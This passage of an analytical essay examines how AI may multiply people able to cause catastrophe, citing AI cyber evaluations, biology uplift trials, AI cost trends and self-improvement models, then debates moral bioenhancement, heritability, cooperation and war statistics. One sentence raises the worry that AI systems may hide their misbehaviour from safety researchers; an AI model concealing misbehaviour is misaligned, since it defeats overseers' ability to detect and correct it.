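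The evidence also goes out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an early study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack with or without AI. The teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans, but they used models from the summer of 2023. Even the laboratory trial used systems that are now more than a year old.

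Researchers have also changed what they compare a model with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices more than an existing one, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one pathogen. This comparison is a sensible way to judge what one new model adds. But if each model improves only a little on the last, a series of these trials could detect no improvement even as the total gain since 2023 becomes large.

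### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack is mostly skilled work at a computer, so AI can cut its cost more directly. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Unlike Zero Energy, that network contained a weak route deliberately left for models to find.

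GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed Zero Energy in every run. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The five hours in the headline was the time of the best run, which cost $50.

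Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials, so they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

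The result therefore does not show how much it would cost to rob a real company, but it does support the view that the models meet part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which covers devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Other tests also show rapid but uneven gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests in which models tried to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

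The AI Security Institute estimates the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer rate is nearly a sixfold increase a year and the older one not quite threefold. But a task that takes twice as long does not necessarily do twice the damage, so these estimates measure skill, and we can infer little from them about the greatest possible harm.

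Access determines how many people could use that skill. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and vets anyone who wants fewer of them. Such controls are much weaker for open-weight models, which people can download and modify. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and later tests found smaller gaps. The institute warns that these gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on general benchmarks.

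### The falling price of AI

The cost of using AI is easier to measure than the cost of an attack. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

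The decline slows over time, which the average doesn't show. When a level of performance is first reached, its price falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. Estimates also vary a lot with the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. These are the prices companies charge, so part of the fall may be due to investors' willingness to cover losses.

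If money were the only obstacle to doing harm, a 13-fold fall in price could let about 47 times as many people afford it. Among the richest people, the number with at least a given amount of wealth often follows a power law. With a typical exponent of 1.5, cutting the price 13-fold multiplies the number who can afford it by 13 to the power 1.5.

But the expertise AI can supply is usually only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 of expert advice and $90,000 of equipment and materials. Free advice from an AI system would cut the total cost by only 10%. If the amounts were reversed, it would cut the total by 90%. A nuclear programme is more like the first case and a cyberattack more like the second, with a biological attack somewhere in between.

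### A century of progress in a decade

These trends could speed up together if AI took over much of the research behind them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with people still thinking at their normal speed. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

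MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after training may be worth another threefold. The estimate also includes growth in the computing power available for running finished models.

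A growth rate that high would make the change sudden. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, a rate 500 times higher is 2,000%, or a 21-fold rise each year. If AI does 1% of the world's research this year, total research effort would grow by 24% over the next year and more than quadruple the year after. By the end of the third year, it would be about 94 times its starting level.

This reasoning makes three large assumptions:

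1. AI can replace human researchers, and not merely help them.
2. Its fast growth continues up to and beyond the point where it matches them.
3. The extra effort turns into new technology without too much waiting for experiments, materials or factories.

Diminishing returns make the third assumption more demanding. If the output of new ideas rises only with the square root of research effort, producing them ten times as fast takes a hundred times the effort. If ideas also become harder to find, the effort has to keep growing after that. In the example above, research effort would still grow a hundredfold in only a little over three years, so diminishing returns alone do not defeat the argument. The argument would fail if the assumed growth rates did not hold, or if there were a bottleneck that extra thinking could not remove.

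Whether AI research can speed itself up is the subject of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in computing power or human staff. Their basic condition is

a + (b × c) > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, excluding any help from better AI. The second term, b × c, measures that help. The same 1% efficiency gain raises AI capabilities by c percent, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up algorithmic research by b percent. In older industries a is well below 1. If a were 0.4 for AI, b × c would have to exceed 0.6.

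Using data available in September 2026, researchers estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9%, but it has been rising recently, so they do not rule out reaching 15% soon. They also describe possible bottlenecks, including too little computing power for experiments or too few people with good judgement about which research to pursue.

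MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument includes growth in computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues deliberately hold fixed, so falling short of 15% does not refute it. The shortfall does mean that, for now, a fast acceleration depends on companies continuing to find capital, chips and electricity. Crossing the threshold would also not be enough to produce a century of general progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research itself, from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

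Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. If a project spends three-quarters of its time waiting for experiments, doing all the thinking instantly would make it only a third faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030, although this lag would give people strong reasons to remove the physical bottlenecks.

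AI seems likely to speed up the development of cyberattacks first. The design of biological weapons could follow, with laboratory work some way behind. Uranium enrichment would probably change least, unless AI also made it much easier to build and run factories.

### Why capability is not the same as danger

A person with a good plan still has to carry it out. Suppose an attack has six steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all six is about 1.6%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the chance of completing all six roughly triples, to 4.7%. But if the novice has only a 1% chance at one step and AI cannot help with it, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however much AI helps with the others. The average uplift over many tasks can therefore matter less than the uplift at the hardest one.

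Most people who gain a dangerous capability will never want to use it. This is more reassuring for pandemics than for cyberattacks, because the money to be made from stolen data and ransoms already gives many people a motive to attack. But criminals who want money have no reason to destroy the society they get it from.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that a system that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to people who want to exploit them and to people who want to repair them. The outcome depends on whether defenders can use it widely before attackers do. Software companies have an advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it, and AI companies can give trusted defenders early access to a new model. But a repair protects only the machines that receive it, so a company that repairs 99% of its 10,000 computers still leaves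 100 open to attack.

Biological defence is harder to speed up in this way. The need for tacit skill and slow experiments holds back vaccine developers as well as attackers, and developers must then manufacture and distribute the vaccine. AI could still help by predicting attacks, and Chan and colleagues suggest that automated research would be a net benefit if forecasting improved before the means of attack did. They worry that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

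Offence could also outpace defence without making attacks more common. Some scholars argue, and others dispute, that the spread of nuclear weapons has kept the peace because each state fears retaliation. But deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. It would do little to stop an anonymous hacker or anyone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

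Nobody measures the number of able actors directly. Researchers have proxies, such as novices' scores in a trial, the number of people who have published on a technique, or the months an open-weight model takes to catch up with the leading ones. A direct count would have to find everyone who has the skill, the equipment, the materials and a suitable AI system, and many of them may not know that they do. The price of AI and the length of the tasks it can complete are both changing several-fold a year, but no one has shown how to convert either into a number of people. Any value of g for biology or cyberattacks is therefore a guess.

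## Whether human dispositions are fixed

If human dispositions were fixed, m in the three-rate model could rise only through deterrence, and keeping up with g would depend almost entirely on institutions. Persson and Savulescu make the most careful argument for something close to this view. They think ordinary moral education changes dispositions far too slowly, so they propose moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or genetic methods to strengthen people's moral motivation.

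### An argument from evolution

The argument that Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend against their critics runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of our species' existence, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Human moral psychology evolved to suit those conditions.
2. It is easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent.
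3. Technology has given a few states the power to end worthwhile life on Earth, and this century it may give that power to millions of people.
4. In a population of billions, some people will want to use it.
5. Despite moral education, people have improved very little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced.
6. Altruism and a sense of justice, the core moral dispositions, have a biological basis, so biomedical treatment should in principle be able to strengthen them.

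They conclude that people should urgently look for such treatments, alongside education and not in place of it.

The claim that harming people is easier than helping them holds up fairly well, although it is the one the bioethicist John Harris attacked hardest. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today, but very few people get the chance to save that many on a given day. Harris points out that a permanent measure such as a smallpox vaccine can save at least as many lives as the disease once took. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme in every country, whereas attackers who released the virus in major airports could kill as many people much faster.

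Still, this asymmetry has no bearing on whether dispositions can change. Persson and Savulescu themselves give a good argument for institutions when they note that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it.

The claim about education is much weaker. Persson and Savulescu give no measure of moral improvement since Confucius, and they quote a calculation by the psychologist Steven Pinker that counts against it. Pinker says that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society, they would have killed two billion instead of 100 million. That would be a twentyfold improvement without any drugs or genetic treatment. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons are now so powerful that one outbreak of violence could end life on Earth. This may be true, but it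 is a point about destructive capability rather than moral improvement.

They have a better argument about motivation. People often know what they ought to do and fail to do it, so teaching them more about right and wrong may not help. But moral education also acts on motivation. For example, children learn to wait their turn mostly through practice, praise and other children's annoyance.

Persson and Savulescu argue that morality has a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins and evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men. They even suggest making men more like women in this respect, or more like the men who already resemble women. The sex difference is poor evidence of a biological basis, because girls and boys also grow up with different expectations. The twin evidence is more relevant, but, as Persson and Savulescu accept, a trait with a biological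 basis can still respond to education.

### What heritability can show

Aggression in mammals, including humans, is highly heritable, according to Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They add that levels of violence nevertheless vary among human populations. Both can be true, because heritability describes differences between individuals and not how far a trait can change. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population at a particular time, that comes from genetic differences:

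heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

The average level of a trait can change even when the trait is highly heritable. Suppose aggression scores in a town have a variance of 100, which means a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points. If genetic differences account for 80 of that 100, heritability is 80%. Now suppose calmer schools and better policing lower everyone's score by 15 points. People differ from each other exactly as much as before, so heritability is still 80%, but the average resident is now less aggressive than about 93% of residents used to be. Height is highly heritable, yet average height in many countries rose by several centimetres during the twentieth century as diets and health improved.

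A trait can also depend heavily on genes yet have almost no heritability. Genes give people two legs, but most of the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents and surgery.

Even when heritability is high, the environment can greatly affect how many people have extreme scores. In the same town, environmental differences account for a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If everyone's environment improved by two of these standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average upbringing and the best 2%, scores would fall by about 9 points. If only people who score at least 30 points above the original average commit serious violence, their share of the town would fall from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 20,000. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the most violent people respond as much as everyone else. The second assumption would be risky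 for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Plasticity is the ability of one genome to produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions. A desert locust that grows up alone avoids other locusts, but crowding makes it seek them out and join a swarm, without any change to its genes. Human violence also depends on the setting. A man with a quick temper may hit a rival where his friends would despise him for walking away, and hold back where he would lose his job for it. Gómez and colleagues argue that the benefits of violence depend on ecology and culture, so evolution need not have produced a constant level of it.

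### What humans inherited from other mammals

To estimate how much lethal violence humans inherited, Gómez and colleagues collected the causes of more than four million deaths across 1,024 mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species, including infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. The average was about 0.3%. Related species tended to have similar percentages, and social, territorial species had higher ones. The researchers used humans' position in the mammalian family tree to predict that humans would cause about 2% of human deaths.

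Rates of lethal violence in related species give a sensible first estimate of the human rate, but they don't set a limit on it. Even chimpanzees and bonobos, which are each other's closest living relatives, have very different levels of lethal violence.

Gómez and colleagues then compared the prediction with records from about 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. Levels were close to 2% in prehistoric populations and well above it in most later periods, then fell markedly in the last 500 years. They were above 2% in chiefdoms (societies with ranks and a ruling family but no full state) and below it in state societies. The researchers warn that levels varied widely within each period and many fatal injuries leave no mark on bones.

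The prehistoric estimate is controversial because it is so low. In *Was Civilization the Cure for Primordial Human Violence?* (Scientific American), the science writer John Horgan contrasts it with Pinker's 15% and the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc's 25%. Gómez and colleagues think theirs is probably lower because they included more populations and gave larger samples more weight.

The way sites are weighted can greatly change an estimate of how many people died violently. If one site has 20 skeletons and another has 980, and each includes 10 violent deaths, the average of the two sites' rates is about 25%, but only 2% of all the people died violently. Averaging the rates gives a small massacre site as much influence as a large cemetery. Pooling the skeletons gives the cemetery far more influence, which is also a problem if small, violent bands rarely left cemeteries. Horgan considers the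 newer estimates more thorough, but weighting by size does not by itself make them more representative.

Readers also disagreed about what the study implied. The biologist Mark Pagel took it as support for Thomas Hobbes, who thought people live in constant conflict until a strong government stops them. Horgan, a long-standing critic of the idea that war is innate, took it as evidence against Hobbes, because violence rose after people settled down. The data partly support both views, since violence was high in most historic periods but low in state societies. As Horgan says, the study also counts murder, infanticide, execution and war together, so it cannot show that humans have an innate tendency to wage war in particular.

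The dispute matters for Persson and Savulescu because their evidence about human nature includes Pinker's comparison and violence among the Yanomamo, a people of the Amazon. In the data of Gómez and colleagues, present-day bands and tribes are more violent than prehistoric ones. Possible reasons include better records of deaths, denser populations and contact with colonial societies. If these explain the difference, the violence of recent tribes is a poor guide to the conditions in which human psychology evolved. But even a prehistoric rate of 15% wouldn't show that conduct is fixed, because it would imply a larger fall to the levels of modern states.

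### Cooperation with strangers

Cooperation, like violence, can test the claim that evolution fitted people to small groups. If evolution left people unable to care much about outsiders, they should find it hard to cooperate with strangers. Psychologists often study such cooperation with public goods games. In a typical version, four strangers each receive $10 and choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $20. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do.

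Mingliang Yuan and colleagues combined 511 American studies of games like this from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. After controlling for differences between the experiments, they found that the cooperation rate rose from 0.38 to 0.46, according to Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*. This rate is the share of their money that players contribute in games that allow partial contributions, and the share of players who choose to cooperate in the others.

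The rise in cooperation is small and may have stopped. In *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (2022), the researchers fit several curves to the data. They prefer a steady upward line, but another curve shows cooperation increasing from 1968 to 1999 and then levelling off, and a third shows no significant change in any period. The year of a study explains only about 2% of the variation in results.

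Students made up 626 of the 660 samples. The other 34 had similar cooperation rates, but we can't learn much from so few samples about how the rest of the population changed. Students may also have learned more about these games over the years, particularly those who study psychology.

A later study, *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found a larger rise in China. It combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. With similar controls, cooperation rose from 0.33 to 0.45 in twenty years. Most participants were again students, and the researchers suggest that official teaching about cooperation may have influenced them. In the journal version, *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (2024), the year explains only about 1% of the variation.

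The rise in cooperation is surprising because trust in other people fell in both countries. One of the researchers, Paul van Lange, suggests in VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* that people in more urban, anonymous societies gradually learn to treat strangers as they once treated friends and acquaintances. They depend on strangers for more of what they need, so they might get used to cooperating even as their opinion of people in general worsens. The data fit this explanation but cannot rule out others, because wealth, city life and living alone all increased over the same decades.

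One finding favours fixity. Yuan and colleagues cite research showing that cooperation varies little between countries, whereas it would probably vary more if culture shaped it strongly. The trends over time still count against a fixed disposition, since sixty years is far too short for genetic change to be a likely cause.

These trends also give a very rough idea of how fast a disposition can change. The rate of non-cooperation fell by about 0.2% a year in the United States and 1% a year in China. Even the slow spread of nuclear weapons to new states, at almost 4% a year until 2006, was faster. Keeping a few dollars is very different from being willing to cause a catastrophe, so these figures should not be used as estimates of m. But if willingness to cause a catastrophe falls no faster than this, the decline in m alone will not offset even moderate growth in the number of capable actors.

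The rules of the game made a bigger difference than the passing of time. On the American estimates, if 38% of players cooperate without talking to each other, about 51% would if they could talk, and about 48% would if they could reward or punish each other. Either change is at least as large as the entire rise over 61 years, and an experimenter can change the rules in an afternoon. These estimates are not exact, because they come partly from comparisons between different studies.

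### Changing people by biomedical means

Dispositions that can change may still change too slowly, so much of this evidence doesn't refute Persson and Savulescu's case for biomedical treatment. Their book *Unfit for the Future* argues that education and social reform alone are unlikely to work quickly enough. But suitable treatments don't exist yet, and in 2011 Persson and Savulescu admitted that finding them would take time, "quite possibly too much time". Their most concrete example is hormonal castration for paedophiles, which suppresses a desire without making anyone more altruistic. More recently, some researchers have discussed psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of that debate, notes the basic objection that people disagree about right and wrong, so they may not agree on what counts as a moral improvement.

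A treatment could also strengthen one moral capacity but make a person's moral judgement worse. Agar argues in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that this is almost inevitable, because a pill is unlikely to improve moral judgements directly. It would strengthen only some of the capacities they depend on and upset the balance between them. For example, a charity worker whose sympathy doubled while her sense of fairness stayed the same might spend the whole budget on the first family she met.

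Drake replies in *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* that strength in one capacity need not make judgement worse. Persson and Savulescu answer in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, rather than waves of sympathy for no reason. They agree that sympathy often focuses too much on nearby suffering and that sound judgement has to guide it. However, they do not have a drug that would achieve their aim.

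The danger of imbalance is greatest among people who already want to use violence. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that enhancement could make some types of malicious actor less dangerous and others more dangerous. A robber with more sympathy might give up robbery, but a militant who thinks only mass violence can end a great injustice might become more determined if the treatment strengthened his sense of justice.

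In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, which helps people reason better. His main worry is that biomedical enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment could make people act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and that nobody thinks those people lack freedom just because they would never commit murder.

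Persson and Savulescu also defend a more extreme thought experiment, the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. Only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as murder or torture, does it change their mind, without their noticing. Persson and Savulescu do not count this as moral enhancement, since it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They argue that people who never consider murder would be as free as before, like someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Would-be murderers would lose some freedom, but their victims would live. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, agrees that critics have trouble explaining why the freedom to do wrong should outweigh this benefit.

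Consent is a more practical difficulty. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, say that bioenhancement is most likely to preserve autonomy when people freely choose it and it weakens a desire that was limiting their autonomy. An alcoholic who takes a drug to reduce cravings is one example. But members of the apocalyptic residual would have little reason to volunteer, so a voluntary programme would miss many of the people in step 4 of the argument. A compulsory programme would need an institution with enormous power over people's minds.

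That institution would have to be trustworthy. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, objects that the people running it would have the same moral defects as everyone else. Harris similarly asks who would regulate the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it, although the machine would stop members from legalising the killing or torture of innocent people. They defend this limit on democracy by citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933. But somebody as fallible as any politician would have to write the permanent rules before the machine started enforcing them.

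Andersson's objection doesn't apply to every kind of moral failing. People who know their own weaknesses can sensibly vote for rules that restrain them, as smokers sometimes support bans on smoking indoors. So imperfect people could run a programme that helped them act on values they already held. They would be much less able to correct mistaken values, since they would use those values to design the programme.

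### Fixed capacities and variable conduct

Much of the disagreement about human nature comes from confusing capacities with conduct. A capacity is what a person could do or feel in some circumstances, and conduct is what they do in the circumstances they are in. The capacities to kill, to favour one's own group and to cooperate with strangers all seem to be old and widespread. Conduct has varied a great deal, and some dispositions have too over the course of decades.

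Progress therefore does not require a new kind of human being, but it can be lost, because the old capacities remain. Persson and Savulescu suspect that opposition to racism often hides a hostility to outsiders that returns when resources run short, citing Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Human genes did not change between the peace and the Second World War, in which Poland lost 17% of its population, according to an estimate that Horgan cites.

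A brief reversal could outweigh many years of improvement. Suppose willingness to cause a catastrophe falls by 1% a year for a century, while the number of capable actors and the chance of stopping them stay the same. The cumulative hazard is then about 63 times the original yearly hazard. A single year with willingness at a hundred times its original level would add more hazard than the whole century did.

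## What the record of violence shows

A trend that would be obvious in homicide could go unnoticed in war. Many thousands of people commit murder each year, mostly independently of each other, so researchers can measure a country's homicide rate fairly accurately and detect a modest change. Wars between states are much rarer, and the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths of the last two centuries.

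### Homicide in Europe

The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected several hundred estimates of homicide rates in Europe, going back to the thirteenth century. By his figures, England's rate fell from about 23 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 7 in the sixteenth and about 1 in the twentieth. Rates in Germany and the Low Countries started higher and fell to about the same level. Italy's rate took longer to fall and was still several times England's in the nineteenth century.

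The early figures are rough because they come from court and coroners' records in particular places, and historians often have to guess the population. A town with 20 murders in ten years had an annual rate of 20 per 100,000 if 10,000 people lived there, but only 13 if 15,000 did. Errors of this size are still too small to explain a fall from 23 to 1. Better medicine cannot explain most of the decline either, because most of it happened before 1900, when surgeons could do little for a deep stab wound.

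Young men did most of the killing throughout. The largest change was in fights between men in public places, and the upper classes gave up violence earlier than everyone else. Eisner discusses several explanations:

- The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that self-control spread from royal courts to the rest of society, as rulers took control of the use of force and people came to depend on each other more.
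- Stronger states gave people courts to turn to instead of revenge.
- Protestantism and modern individualism weakened the duty to defend the honour of a family or group.

Eisner points out that scholars mostly devised these theories after they knew about the decline, so the decline is a weak test of them. State power alone does not explain it well. Homicide fell early in the loosely governed Dutch Republic but stayed high in parts of Italy with active courts and harsh punishments. The theories also mix people's dispositions with institutions, and we can't separate the two using the homicide figures.

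England's annual homicide rate fell from 23 to about 1 per 100,000 people over roughly six centuries, an average of about 0.5% a year. Cooperation with strangers has changed at a similarly slow pace.

Homicide rates can also change much faster. In many Western countries they roughly doubled between the 1960s and the early 1990s and then fell again. By official counts, El Salvador's rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Much of the later fall came after the government jailed more than 1% of the population under emergency powers. The character of Salvadorans can hardly have changed that much in nine years. This is a clear case of an institution restraining people, and it did serious harm to those it imprisoned without a proper trial.

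The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The rate was about 15 in the Americas and just over 2 in Europe.

### Pinker's case

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run, though with many reversals. He doesn't claim that human nature has changed. In his view people have always had motives for violence, such as revenge and the desire for dominance, and also capacities that restrain it, such as empathy and self-control. He names five historical forces that have favoured restraint:

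- governments that keep a monopoly on the legitimate use of force
- trade, which makes other people worth more alive than dead
- the growing influence of women
- literacy, travel and mass media, which help people see things from a stranger's point of view
- the wider use of reason, which leads people to treat violence as a problem to solve.

Government and trade work largely by changing incentives, while the other three are closer to moral change.

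Pinker's argument about war is narrower than his book's reputation suggests. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel write in *After the Hemoclysm* that it rests mainly on the long peace, the period since 1945 with few large wars between states, and on the years after the Cold War. Pinker describes earlier European war as rising and falling, with peaks during the wars of religion, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, and the two world wars.

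The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" in 1986 to describe the absence of all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, not an end to all wars. He was astonished that the two countries had avoided such a war despite so many provocations.

Pinker also accepts the fact his critics rely on most, writing that a war that kills 100 million people is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

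### Why fat tails hide trends

Battle deaths per war follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates how strange this is by imagining that Americans' heights varied in a similar way, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people one at a time would often meet a long run of short ones before the next giant, and might wrongly conclude that people were shrinking.

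The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that war sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. Clauset estimates α at about 1.53, using the 51 wars since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability of a war with at least x deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

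From this, we can estimate that a war that has reached 7,061 deaths has about a 1 in 60 chance of becoming as large as the Second World War. There were 51 wars that reached 7,061 deaths in 181 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one war that large is about 37% per century. Clauset's fuller calculation, which averages over many fits to the data, gives 43%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyze 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years. Those with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts happen at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. They also argue that the average size of past conflicts underestimates the true average, because the record probably doesn't include the worst that could happen.

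In that paper, Cirillo and Taleb conclude only that the data neither favour nor count against a structural change in violence. A year later, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* (2016), they wrote that there is "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) cites a reply by Michael Spagat and Pinker, who argue that anyone who denies a change after the Second World War has to compare the periods immediately before and after it. The seventy years after 1945 make up only about 3.5% of Cirillo and Taleb's record, so the frequency of large wars could have halved in 1945 with little effect on the record as a whole. Cirillo and Taleb have also not made their data public.

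### Clauset's tests

Clauset compares large wars before 1940 with those from 1940 on, using the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 interstate wars that started between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

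He then simulated histories in which the likely sizes of wars stay the same over time. Each simulation keeps the 95 starting dates but gives every war a size picked at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories include a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so an unchanging process would quite often produce a peace as long as the real one. About 11% include a cluster as bad as 1914–1939.

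The 62% figure counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, including the nineteenth century. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be only about 10%. The 10% figure is the better test for someone who had a reason to expect a change after 1945, such as the founding of the United Nations. But it overstates the evidence for a change if people chose 1945 because they had already noticed how peaceful the following decades were, as Gaddis had by 1986.

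Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last before an unchanging process could no longer plausibly explain it. If large wars keep starting once every 12.8 years, it would take about another 100 years after 2003 before 95% of simulated histories contained more large wars than the real one. Even with no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought whom and why, might shorten it further.

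None of this shows that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset accepts that it may have changed, but thinks the change cannot have been dramatic. He is puzzled that the statistics look so stable when population, technology and the number of states have changed so much. He raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so.

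The model also leaves out destructive capability. In the *Nautilus* interview, Clauset says it implies a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. Since no such war has happened, he takes the figure as a sign that the statistics of war must have changed in the more distant past, not as a forecast. But a war that large was impossible until about 1800, when the world's population reached a billion. A curve fitted to past wars also cannot show how many people would die if two nuclear powers used most of their weapons.

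### Deaths or deaths per person

Pinker usually divides deaths by population, so the death rate can fall even when wars have not changed. The world had about 1.05 billion people in 1823 and 6.4 billion in 2003. A war that killed 100,000 people would have killed 9.5 out of every 100,000 people alive in 1823, but only 1.6 in 2003. If identical wars had started at regular intervals between those years, the death rate would still have fallen by more than 80%.

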